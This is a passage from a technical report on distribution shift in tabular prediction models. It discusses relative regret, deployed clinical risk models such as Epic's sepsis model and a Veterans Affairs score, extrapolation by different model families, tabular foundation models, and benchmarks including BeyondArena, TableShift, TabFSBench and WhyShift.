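Conversely, the shift gap can be small when the relative regret is large. Suppose a lender's model is wrong on 15% of rows in both the old and the new region, so its shift gap is zero. If a model trained in the new region would be wrong on only 10%, the relative regret is again 50%, and the lender is losing money by keeping the old model, which the shift gap doesn't reflect.

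Liu and colleagues calculated relative regret for five datasets that researchers often use to compare performance between demographic groups. They trained XGBoost on the largest group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. The relative regret was small in all five datasets, which suggests that the relation between features and label was similar in both groups.

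TableShift trained no models on $Q$, so its published results do not give the relative regret, though they sometimes give a lower limit. On the home-equity data, XGBoost was wrong on 56.9% of the deployment rows. Answering "yes" for every row would have been wrong on only 43.1%, so the relative regret is at least $0.569/0.431 - 1$, or 32%. The results give no such limit for the lead task. With 8% of poor children affected, a model trained on those children might also be most accurate when answering "no" for nearly all of them, and the relative regret would then be close to zero despite the gap.

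The denominator of relative regret is hard to estimate in practice because it requires enough labelled rows from $Q$ to train a good model. With too few, the comparison model will be poor and the old one will look better than it is. Relative regret can also exaggerate small differences when errors are rare. If the old model has an error rate of 2% and the comparison model 1%, relative regret is 100%, although the old model makes only one more error per hundred predictions.

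### A sepsis model in American hospitals

Benchmarks simulate deployment, but some models have records from actual use. One of the best documented predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a penalised logistic regression with fixed coefficients.

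Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on studies at three sites. A 2021 external validation by Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its positive predictions were correct. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. Chance explains almost none of the variation between its sites. AUCs from external validations range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

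Distribution shift is a plausible cause, but nobody has shown that it was the main one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list three possible reasons, which are limited generalisability, the use of antibiotics as a feature, and the use of nonclinical labels for sepsis. An order for antibiotics often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so part of the model's original score may have come from what staff already knew. If the vendor and the hospitals defined the sepsis label differently, the model's score would differ between them even on the same patients.

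Wong, Currey and colleagues removed the last of these differences from their comparison by using one definition of sepsis across four health systems, with 227,091 hospital visits in all. The original model's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. They also tested the second version, a boosted-tree model that each health system had adjusted to its own past patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original in all four systems.

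The improvement does not prove that local data corrected a shift, because Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier problems with its method. Every site had adjusted the new version before using it, so the study cannot show how well it would have worked without local data.

The remaining ten-point spread suggests that sepsis is harder to predict in some hospitals' patients. AUC was lower at the two specialist centres, where sepsis more often developed after admission. Earlier research found that such cases are more complex than infections already present on admission. This may also explain part of the first version's poor performance at some sites.

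Another Epic model, which predicts unplanned readmission, lost much less accuracy. The same meta-analysis pooled five studies and found an AUC of 0.70, compared with the 0.73 Epic had reported from one site.

### A risk score for veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a logistic regression to predict which of more than five million patients will die or enter hospital within 90 days. It trained the model on 2016 records and put it into use in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the original coefficients to patients from each December from 2016 to 2020 and treated the 10% with the highest scores as high-risk.

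The share of flagged patients who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020, and the number of false alarms rose by an estimated 18,288. AUC remained stable, so the model was still about as good at ranking patients by risk, but the outcome rate had fallen from 3.76% to 2.97%.

The lower outcome rate accounts for nearly all of the decline. The share of flagged patients who have the outcome is the share of all cases that the model catches, multiplied by the outcome rate and divided by the share of patients flagged. In 2016 the model caught 48.4% of cases:

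$$\frac{0.484 \times 3.76\%}{9.99\%} \approx 18.2\%, \qquad \frac{0.484 \times 2.97\%}{9.99\%} \approx 14.4\% .$$

The second figure, which changes only the outcome rate and keeps the model's ability to catch cases at its 2016 level, almost matches the 2020 result. When the outcome becomes rarer but the model must still flag a tenth of all patients, more of the flags will be wrong.

The reason for the lower outcome rate is less clear. Kolla and colleagues link the decline mainly to the pandemic, when veterans used hospitals differently. Nineteen of the model's inputs shifted noticeably between 2016 and 2020, including hospital admissions, office visits and laboratory results. But when they retrained the model on the 2016 data without those inputs, the decline was no smaller. They did not measure whether the relation between inputs and outcome had changed.

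The timing also only partly fits the pandemic. Nearly two-thirds of the decline had appeared among patients scored in December 2019, whose 90 days ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached the United States. Kolla and colleagues note that outcome rates can also change because of better data, new diagnostic criteria or a different mix of patients.

Accuracy alone did not reveal the problem, since it was 89.9% in both 2016 and 2020. The model produced more false positives, but it also missed fewer cases as the outcome became rarer, and the two changes offset each other. Several Veterans Affairs offices use the model's risk flags to check how many high-risk patients receive palliative care. By 2020, 69% of the flagged patients who had received a palliative care visit were false positives, up from 61% in 2018.

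## How each type of model fails

If people with the same features start to behave differently, every model trained on the old rows will be wrong about them. Model families differ more when new rows have feature values that were not in the training data, because each family extends the old pattern in its own way. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) notes that few studies have examined how each family's built-in tendencies affect its performance under shift. Simple arithmetic can show several of these tendencies.

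### Predictions outside the training range

Suppose an estate agent has sold four identical flats, one a year, for $100,000, $110,000, $120,000 and $130,000. The only feature is the year, numbered 1 to 4, and the agent wants to predict prices for years 5 and 6. If the rise continues, the prices will be $140,000 and $150,000.

A decision tree can fit the four rows exactly by splitting at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Its last leaf contains only year 4, so it predicts 130 for every later year. Boosting doesn't help. The thresholds lie between training values, so every tree puts year 6 in the same leaf as year 4, and the sum of the trees is the same for both:

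$$F_M(6) = F_0 + \eta\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(6) = F_0 + \eta\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(4) = F_M(4).$$

A neural network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, is made of straight pieces. Beyond its last bend it continues in a straight line. The function

$$100 + 10\max(0,\, x-1)$$

fits all four prices and gives the right answers for years 5 and 6. But so does a network with a second unit that switches on only after year 4:

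$$100 + 10\max(0,\, x-1) + 20\max(0,\, x-4).$$

This network also fits the four rows perfectly, yet it predicts 160 for year 5 and 190 for year 6. A penalty on large weights during training favours the simpler network, but the data do not rule out the other one.

Retrieval models look up similar training rows and combine their labels. In the plainest version, the prediction is a weighted average

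$$\hat y(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, y_i ,$$

where the weights are positive, add up to 1 and are larger for more similar rows. Such an average can never exceed the highest price in the table. With equal weights on the two nearest years, the prediction for every later year is 125.

| | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Price if the rise continues | 140 | 150 |
| Boosted trees | 130 | 130 |
| ReLU network with one unit | 140 | 150 |
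| ReLU network with two units | 160 | 190 |
| Average of the two nearest years | 125 | 125 |

A tree's constant prediction can be more accurate than a straight line. If prices fall back to 120 by year 6, the tree is wrong by 10 and the one-unit network by 30. A constant prediction also limits the error caused by a typo, such as an income with three extra zeros.

The same difference affects predicted probabilities. A classifier usually computes a score $s$ and converts it to the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose the score is 1 at the edge of the training data, which gives a probability of 73%. A boosted-tree model will still predict 73% much further out. A ReLU network whose score rises by 0.5 per unit will have a score of 6 ten units further out, so it will predict 99.8% even though it has no training data there.

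Analysts can often remove a trend before training. If they train a tree to predict the yearly increase instead of the price, the label is 10 in every row, so the tree predicts 10. Adding that to the last known price of 130 gives 140 for year 5.

### Neighbours that are out of date

Retrieval models can also go wrong within the training range. Suppose the agent's table now includes flats of different sizes, and a new flat comes up for sale in year 4. The most similar flat in the table is the same size and on the same street, but it sold in year 1 for 100. If the model gives little weight to the year when it measures similarity, it will predict about 100 for a flat now worth 130.

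The retrieval model TabR-S did worse relative to other models on TabReD's later rows than on random ones, which may partly be because its neighbours were outdated. XGBoost's lead over the MLPs also shrank on the later rows, as one would expect if trees could not follow trends. The experiment did not isolate either cause.

### What foundation models practise on

A tabular foundation model has no fixed rule for values outside the training range. Its behaviour there depends on its design and on the artificial tables in its pretraining. Prior Labs' TabPFN-3.5, for example, receives several versions of each number, including a rescaled value and its rank among the training values in the same column. Years 5 and 6 would both rank above all four training years, so the model cannot distinguish them by rank, but it can by their rescaled values.

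Some of these models have the same weakness as retrieval models, because old labels can directly influence their new predictions. For classification, TabPFN-3.5 computes its output by attention over the labels of the training rows. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe another foundation model in *TabAbax*. They cite a study that found similarity-based prediction in several differently designed networks, and they warn that training rows from a shifted distribution can silently make the predictions worse.

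Pretraining adds a problem of its own. To make an artificial table for TabAbax, a program first chooses the numbers of rows and columns. It draws a random causal graph, which specifies which variables influence which, and computes each variable from those that influence it with a random function. Some variables become features and one becomes the label. The program then divides the rows into labelled rows $S$, which the network reads, and rows $T$, whose labels it must predict. In the form given by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, pretraining minimises the average loss over many such tables:

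$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(S,T)}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T} \ell\big(f_\theta(x; S),\, y\big)\right],$$

where $f_\theta(x;S)$ is the network's prediction for features $x$ after reading $S$.

In most pretraining, the same graph and functions generate both $S$ and $T$. The network therefore does best by treating the labelled rows as a fair sample of the new ones. Suppose that each artificial table has a single default rate, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and no useful features. One table has 5 defaults among its first 50 loans and 10 among the next 50. The prediction with the lowest expected log loss is

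$$\frac{15+1}{100+2} = 15.7\%,$$

whatever the order of the loans. Now suppose that the generator draws a new rate after 50 loans, that the rows to predict come from the second period, and that a column records the period. The best prediction becomes

$$\frac{10+1}{50+2} = 21.2\%.$$

Pretraining a network only on tables of the first kind does not train it to give the second answer, even if the user's table has a date column.

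Developers have begun to vary the pretraining data. TAFFY's generator builds half of its tables from up to four related environments, which differ in label proportions, features or the mechanisms behind the features. But it pools the environments before prediction, so the rows to predict come from the same environments as the labelled rows. Prior Labs added tables in which the test rows belong to a group absent from the training rows. An earlier variant, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, used tables whose mechanisms change over time.

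### BeyondArena's comparison

For *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142. Most of the rejected datasets were duplicates, did not represent a real application or did not come from a prediction task. Duplicates were hard to recognise because users often upload the same table to several repositories under different names without citing its source. The curators tried using AI agents to fill in missing dataset information, but the agents invented details and judged poorly, so people made the final decisions. At least one of four curators reviewed each selected dataset, and two or more reviewed about half.

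The comparison covered 11 models. Three were foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT), which Purucker and colleagues used without tuning. The eight conventional models were a linear model, random forest, ExtraTrees, the three boosted-tree programs and two neural networks, RealMLP and TabM. They tried 25 random settings for each conventional model and combined the results into an ensemble.

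BeyondArena summarises the results as Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model rated $D$ points above another should beat it in a share of comparisons equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}} .$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. XGBoost with default settings always has a rating of 1,000.

Foundation models did best on datasets with random splits and on those with up to 10,000 training rows. As a group, they trailed the tuned conventional models on temporal, grouped and large datasets. They significantly outperformed the other models on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional model on another 20%. They were clearly worse on 42 datasets.

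Dataset size explains much of the weakness on temporal tasks. Of the temporal datasets, 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest. TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT did not run on tables that large, so the benchmark gave them the scores of a default random forest. This lowered their ratings but is not the whole explanation, because TabICLv2 and the newer TabPFN-3 ran on the large tables and still fell far behind.

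To separate these effects, Purucker and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the rank of the best foundation model from each dataset's properties. The only significant properties were having more than 100,000 training rows and having a grouped split. This is weak evidence that temporal splits do no harm by themselves, because only nine of the 21 temporal datasets are below the size limit.

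Foundation models have trouble with grouped data, perhaps partly because their settings are not tuned on held-out groups. Suppose two hospitals supply 5,000 rows each. One uses scanner A and has many readmissions, while the other uses scanner B and has few. A model that treats the rows as independent has 10,000 examples suggesting that the scanner predicts readmission, but they come from only two hospitals, and the pattern may fail at a third. With data from more hospitals, an analyst can hold out whole hospitals and choose settings that rely less on such patterns, but a foundation model used without tuning doesn't get this correction.

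Some of the curators develop the foundation models TabPFN or TabICLv2, and one is an author of RealMLP, a conventional model. The findings on grouped and large data are more credible because the foundation model developers published them even though they were unfavourable to their own products. More tuning could have increased the conventional models' lead, while fine-tuning the foundation models might have reduced it.

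### TabPFN-3.5 and its rivals

In Prior Labs' tests, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional models on grouped and temporal datasets with up to 100,000 rows, but not on the full sets. The result on grouped data depends on how the test treats the group identifier. When each row has its own label, BeyondArena normally deletes the identifier. Prior Labs gave it to the TabPFN models as a category, which raised TabPFN-3.5's rating considerably:

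| Grouped datasets | Without the identifier | With the identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 rows | 1,240 (6th) | 1,288 (1st) |
| All sizes | 1,187 (9th) | 1,267 (4th) |

Including the group identifier is not in itself leakage, because the test groups are new and their identifiers contain no information about their labels. A hospital would also usually know which rows belong to the same patient. The identifier may help the model detect that 10,000 rows come from only two hospitals. Prior Labs argue that including it makes the comparison fairer, because conventional models already benefit from validation on held-out groups.

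However, Prior Labs, the developer of TabPFN-3.5, both ran the test and changed the rule. It tried several ways of supplying the identifier to every family of model and found a benefit only for the TabPFN models and TabFM, a foundation model from Google. It used default settings, so it could not rule out that tuned conventional models would benefit too. Choosing the input format by its benchmark results can also slightly overstate how well a model would perform on new datasets.

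Other developers also report that grouped data remain difficult. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that its model ranks fourth on grouped tasks, behind tuned versions of RealMLP, TabM and LightGBM, and ninth on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. The developers pretrained the model on i.i.d. tables of at most 60,000 rows, which plausibly explains both results. *OrionMoE-v1.0* (2026) gives its own foundation model a rating of 979 on grouped tasks, compared with 1,220 for tuned RealMLP. With that gap, RealMLP should win about 80% of comparisons between the two.

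The reports rank models differently on temporal tasks. *OrionMoE-v1.0* gives tuned RealMLP the highest rating, 1,325, and Prior Labs also found tuned MLPs ahead. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* puts TabPFN-3.5 first and its own model third, three points behind. A three-point lead corresponds to winning 50.4% of the time, so it is weak evidence that one model is better. Ratings also depend on which other models are included, so they aren't comparable across reports.

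Overall rankings can hide these weaknesses because most of BeyondArena's datasets have random splits. The October 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* gives Kumo Tabular 1,429 points, TabPFN-3.5 1,377 and tuned RealMLP 1,225. These ratings imply that Kumo Tabular beats RealMLP in 76% of comparisons and TabPFN-3.5 beats it in 71%. The corresponding figures on TabArena, which contains only i.i.d. tasks, are 94% and 90%. BeyondArena also has more large tables, so grouped and temporal splits are not the only reason for the difference.

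### Foundation models on TableShift

BeyondArena ranks models on rows from new groups or later dates, but does not measure how much worse each model does on them than on a random test set. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza et al.) measures this drop for nine foundation models on three TableShift tasks: home-equity credit, voting and raised blood lead in children. Each model ran at default settings with five random seeds.

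AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest losses on the lead task and the smallest on voting. TabFM and LimiX have no results for voting because they needed too much computation. On home-equity credit, TabICL and TabICLv2 had the highest AUC under shift but were only average on the in-distribution test.

These losses in AUC are easier to interpret than TableShift's losses in accuracy, because AUC does not depend on the proportion of positive rows. If only that proportion changes, as in strict label shift, a fixed model's AUC stays the same. Loza and colleagues describe the home-equity task as label shift, but any real loss of AUC there means that the distribution of features within each label also changed.

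Some of the measured losses may be due to chance. The in-distribution test set for home-equity credit has only 278 rows, about 71 of them positive. With an AUC of 0.72, a standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.04. The lead task has more test rows, 1,476, but only about 43 are positive, so its standard error is similar. Repeating the run with five seeds does not reduce this error, because the test rows stay the same. All nine models lose accuracy, but these losses are not independent confirmations, because an unusually easy test set would raise all their in-distribution scores.

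The study included no boosted trees or ordinary MLPs, so it does not show whether foundation models lose more or less performance under shift than those models do. Its comparison between models pretrained on real tables and those pretrained on synthetic tables is unreliable, because the paper lists TabFM under real data but elsewhere describes its pretraining tables as synthetic.

### Missing and changed columns

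A column can disappear after deployment when a sensor breaks or a supplier stops providing it. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 12 datasets, four each with two-class, multi-class and numerical labels. They trained each model on all the columns, then removed some from the test rows. They filled each gap with the column's training average or, for a categorical column, its most common value. For each number of missing columns, they averaged the results over up to 10,000 random combinations of columns.

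The table shows results with 60% of the columns missing. The losses are relative to each model's own score with all columns present, and the ranks compare the models with one another.

| Model | Accuracy loss, two classes | Rank, before → after | Rise in error, numerical labels | Rank, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 15.5% | 2 → 5 | 91.6% | 1 → 1 |
| XGBoost | 26.1% | 3 → 23 | 84.0% | 3 → 6 |
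| Plain MLP | 10.7% | 13 → 6 | 12.8% | 9 → 10 |
| ModernNCA (retrieval) | 30.1% | 1 → 24 | 55.9% | 4 → 2 |
| TabPFN (original version) | 16.5% | 7 → 12 | – | – |
| TabTransformer (neural network) | 7.8% | 24 → 20 | 0.2% | 19 → 18 |

A model whose error rises little under shift can still be a poor choice. TabTransformer's error on numerical labels hardly rose, but the model ranked near the bottom before and after the shift. CatBoost's error nearly doubled, but it still ranked first. Robustness mattered more for two-class tasks, where ModernNCA had the best average rank with all columns present but ranked 22nd once 20% were missing.

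Filling in missing values with averages can mislead trees in particular. In the earlier example, the lender's low earners default at a rate of 25% and its high earners at 5%. A tree trained on this data might split at an income of 30,000. If the income column then disappears and the lender fills it with the average, 40,000, every applicant lands in the high-income leaf. The average predicted default rate falls from 15% to 5%, although the applicants haven't changed. A linear regression on income would predict 15% for everyone, because its prediction at the average income equals the average default rate.

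The loss also tended to be larger when the missing columns were more strongly correlated with the label. Across the experiments, the correlation between the loss and the sum of those columns' correlations with the label was 0.74. Models retrained on the remaining columns consistently did better than the original models with the missing columns filled in. With a foundation model, the analyst can get a similar effect without retraining by deleting the missing column from the labelled rows too. *TabFSBench* did not test this, and its TabPFN results are for an early version.

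The benchmark also leaves out new columns, which an existing model normally ignores, and columns whose meaning changes. A change of units can do more damage than a missing column. If the lender's supplier starts recording income in thousands, 40,000 becomes 40 and the tree puts every applicant in the low-income leaf, which raises the average predicted default rate to 25%. A retrieval model would compare all the new applicants with the poorest people in the table. None of these models would report an error, because 40 is a valid number.

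## Finding which part of the distribution changed

A shift gap measures how much accuracy a model lost but doesn't show why. If the new population contains more people of a kind the model always predicted poorly, the old data may still be enough to improve it. If people with the same features now behave differently, the analyst probably needs new labels or new columns. An analyst with some labelled deployment rows can estimate how much of the loss comes from each cause, even if there are too few rows to train a new model.

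### Splitting the loss into three terms

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, keep the model fixed and change one part of the distribution at a time. With the loss $\ell$ again 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the average loss of model $f$ on rows with features $x$ is

$$R_P(x) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid X=x], \qquad R_Q(x) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid X=x].$$

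If $R_Q(x)$ is higher than $R_P(x)$, the model does worse on people with the same features, so the relationship between the features and the label must have changed. But this comparison requires rows with similar features from both distributions. For example, a lender that never had student applicants before can't make the comparison for students because it has no old error rate for them.

Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a shared distribution $S$ of the features. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of $x$ under $P$ and $Q$, then

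$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)} .$$

This is large where both probabilities are large and zero where either is zero. When $p$ and $q$ are equal everywhere, $S$ is the same as both. Adding and subtracting the average losses over $S$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{common rows}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{concept shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new rows}} .$$

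The common-rows term is large if the model already did badly on the kinds of row found in both distributions. The concept-shift term measures the effect of a change in how the label depends on the features, with the distribution of the features held fixed. The new-rows term is large if the model does badly on rows that are frequent in deployment but were rare or absent in training. The common-rows and new-rows terms add up to the performance drop caused by changes in the features.

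Suppose that a lender starts to accept students, and that its model's error rates also change:

| Applicants | Share before | Share now | Share in $S$ | Error before | Error now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 75% | 25% | 60% | 8% | 12% |
| Self-employed | 25% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 28% |
| Students | 0% | 50% | 0% | – | 30% |

For salaried applicants, $pq/(p+q)$ is $0.75 \times 0.25 / 1 = 0.1875$. For the self-employed it is $0.25 \times 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.125$. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 60% and 40%.

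The model's overall error rose from 11% to 25%. With the applicant mix in $S$, the error would be $0.6 \times 8\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 12.8\%$ at the old rates and $0.6 \times 12\% + 0.4 \times 28\% = 18.4\%$ at the new ones. Of the 14-point increase, 1.8 points therefore come from common rows, 5.6 from concept shift and 6.6 from new rows.

### Estimating the terms

A real table has too many combinations of feature values to estimate the share of each by counting. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell old rows from new ones, as in adversarial validation. With equally many rows of each kind, the classifier's predicted probability $\pi(x)$ that a row is new estimates $q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. This ratio is proportional to $s(x)/p(x)$, so weighting each old row by $\pi(x)$ and each new row by $1-\pi(x)$ makes both tables resemble $S$.

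If the lender has 400 rows from each period, a perfect classifier gives $\pi = 0.25$ for salaried applicants, 0.5 for the self-employed and 1 for students. The old model was wrong on 24 of the 300 old salaried applicants and 20 of the 100 self-employed. The weighted error is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 24 + 0.5 \times 20}{0.25 \times 300 + 0.5 \times 100} = \frac{16}{125} = 12.8\%,$$

which agrees with the direct calculation.

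Labelled deployment rows are usually scarcer than training rows. If they make up a share $\alpha$ of the pooled table, the weights become

$$w_P = \frac{\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}, \qquad w_Q = \frac{1-\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)} .$$

Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose causes they knew, using random forests that predict employment from census data. In one experiment they trained a model on West Virginia without the education column and tested it on Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. In two others they trained on data with too many young people. The table gives the estimated terms in percentage points, with standard errors from bootstrapping the rows.

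| Training → deployment | Common rows | Concept shift | New rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, without education | 0.8 ± 0.7 | 6.3 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 0.7 |
| Only people up to 25 → everyone | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.4 | 17.2 ± 0.3 |
| Too many people up to 25 → everyone | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 0.3 ± 1.0 | 5.2 ± 0.6 |

The estimates match the known causes, and remedies aimed at those causes improved accuracy. Adding education as a feature raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. For the model trained only on young people, training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented, reweighting the existing rows raised it from 69% to 80%.

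### When the decomposition misleads

The method works poorly when $P$ and $Q$ have little overlap. In the lending example, nobody knows how students would have repaid under the old conditions. Their 30% error rate might reflect a group that was always hard to predict or a recession that hit everyone, but the method counts all of it in the new-rows term, which can therefore hide concept shift outside the overlap. If there is no overlap, the three terms are undefined.

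A poor classifier also gives wrong weights. If it can't distinguish old rows from new ones, $\pi$ is 0.5 for every row, and all rows in each table get equal weight. The weighted errors then equal the original 11% and 25%, so the method attributes all 14 points to concept shift. If the classifier memorises the rows, most weights fall close to zero and a few unusual rows determine the result. Cai and colleagues recommend a classifier that fits the data slightly more closely than would be best for prediction, but know of no reliable automatic way to choose how closely.

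The terms also depend somewhat on the choice of $S$. If $S$ were based on the smaller of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ instead, half of the lender's applicants in $S$ would be salaried and half self-employed, and the terms would be 3, 6 and 5 points. Cai and colleagues report that this choice had little effect on their conclusions.

The concept-shift term can be zero even when behaviour has changed. If the error rose by 4 points for salaried applicants and fell by 6 for the self-employed, the term would be $0.6 \times 4 - 0.4 \times 6 = 0$.

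The method also counts most label shift as concept shift, because a change in label proportions normally changes $P(Y \mid X)$. In the label-shift example at the start of the report, the decomposition attributes about 5.4 of the 6 points of lost accuracy to concept shift. An analyst who suspects label shift can replace $X$ with $Y$ throughout the method. The middle term then compares losses within each label value and is zero for any model under strict label shift.

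The share of the loss attributed to concept shift can also depend on how the model represents its inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks on satellite images, using each network's internal features as $X$. The network with ordinary training lost 7.4 points of accuracy on later images, almost none of it from concept shift. The other network, trained with a method called DANN that makes the internal features of old and new images hard to tell apart, lost 7.0 points. DANN nearly removed the loss from changed features, but concept shift accounted for 5.3 points.

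### WhyShift

Liu and colleagues applied this decomposition to the WhyShift benchmark. Three of its five datasets come from an American census survey, and models use them to predict whether people earn at least $50,000, whether they lived at the same address a year earlier, and whether they have public health insurance. In the other two, models predict whether a traffic accident causes a long delay and whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes.

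Liu and colleagues trained 22 methods in over 86,000 configurations and studied seven shifts in detail. The table gives XGBoost's loss of accuracy and the share of that loss due to concept shift. It also gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in deployment accuracy across all tested configurations that a straight-line fit on training-population accuracy explains.

| Shift | Accuracy loss, points | Due to concept shift | $R^2$ |
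|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Same address, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger → mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

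The last shift is artificial. Liu and colleagues changed the proportions of age groups within California to create a strong covariate shift.

Pairing each training population with several deployment populations gives 169 pairs across the seven settings. Among the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, concept shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% and for more than 60% of it in 70.2%. The paper's main text describes all 169 pairs as having losses this large, but its appendix shows that 169 is the total before pairs with smaller losses were excluded.

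Across the full benchmark's 20 natural settings, the published counts add up to 348 pairs with losses above 5 points. Concept shift was the main cause in 280 of them (80%). The exceptions were concentrated in a few settings. Changed features were the main cause in all four pairs that compare different years, and in 35 of the 49 pairs for accident models trained in California, Florida or Minnesota.

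WhyShift is good evidence that people with the same census answers differ between American states. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a lender uses a model in the same place a year later. Its state pairs are also not independent, since the same states appear in many of them.

Tree ensembles were competitive in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy as other methods. Methods designed for unbalanced data or for fairness did about as well as the XGBoost models they were built on. Liu and colleagues tried different ways of choosing a model's settings for the move from California to Puerto Rico. Choosing settings for the worst-off subgroup in California made little difference, but using labelled validation rows from Puerto Rico substantially improved tree ensembles and methods that train for a worst case.

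### From California to Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues used the income task to show how diagnosing a shift can lead to a remedy. They trained XGBoost on data from 20,000 Californians and reported that its accuracy was 10.3 points lower in Puerto Rico, although the accuracies in their chart, 81.4% and 71.8%, differ by only 9.6. They then looked for groups of people for whom the relationship between features and income differed between the two places.

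Their algorithm starts with the same domain classifier and weights. It trains one model on the weighted California rows and another on the weighted Puerto Rico rows, so both learn from a similar mix of people. A shallow decision tree then predicts the absolute difference between the two models' predictions, $|f_P(x) - f_Q(x)|$. Each leaf describes a group in simple terms, and the algorithm returns the groups with large differences. Here it found college graduates who worked roughly full-time in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

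To test whether this was useful, Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled rows from Puerto Rico to the California training data. They drew the rows either from the whole population or from the group the algorithm had found. For five types of model, rows from that group improved accuracy more. Tests with 100, 200 and 300 rows gave similar results.

This comparison leaves out the labels needed to find the group. Liu and colleagues describe having 4,000 rows from the deployment population, and an analyst with that many labels could train on all of them. With few rows, LightGBM and XGBoost overfitted the Puerto Rico data, so Liu and colleagues used a random forest to find the group. They also propose an untested version that trains only the California model and looks for groups where its errors in Puerto Rico are large.

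The identified jobs often require good communication, so Liu and colleagues suspected that language was a factor. They added each person's English proficiency from the census survey to the data. In Puerto Rico, this reduced XGBoost's loss of accuracy from 10.3 to 2.1 points and improved all 22 methods. It made no significant difference in South Dakota.

The improvement does not prove that language caused the original loss. In the data, 89.4% of people in Puerto Rico earned less than $50,000, compared with 58.9% in California. Any column that made the model predict low incomes more often would have raised its accuracy in Puerto Rico, and English proficiency may have worked partly by identifying the island's residents. Even with the new column, XGBoost's accuracy was 79.7%, lower than the 89.4% from predicting a low income for everyone. Liu and colleagues call the case an illustration rather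 than a rigorous analysis.

### Does accuracy before the shift predict accuracy after it?

In research on images, models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, and the two often fall close to a straight line, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 on TableShift, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.66. On WhyShift's six natural shifts, $R^2$ ranges from 0.04 to 0.75.

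These results can both be correct because WhyShift fits a separate line for each shift, whereas TableShift's correlation pools 15 tasks and so partly reflects differences in difficulty between tasks.

TableShift also includes only the best configuration of each method, while WhyShift includes up to 200 per method, some of them badly tuned. In the income task, a model that always predicts a low income is 58.9% accurate in California and 89.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Configurations close to that model would weaken the linear relationship between accuracy in the two places, even if the well-tuned models ranked the same in both.

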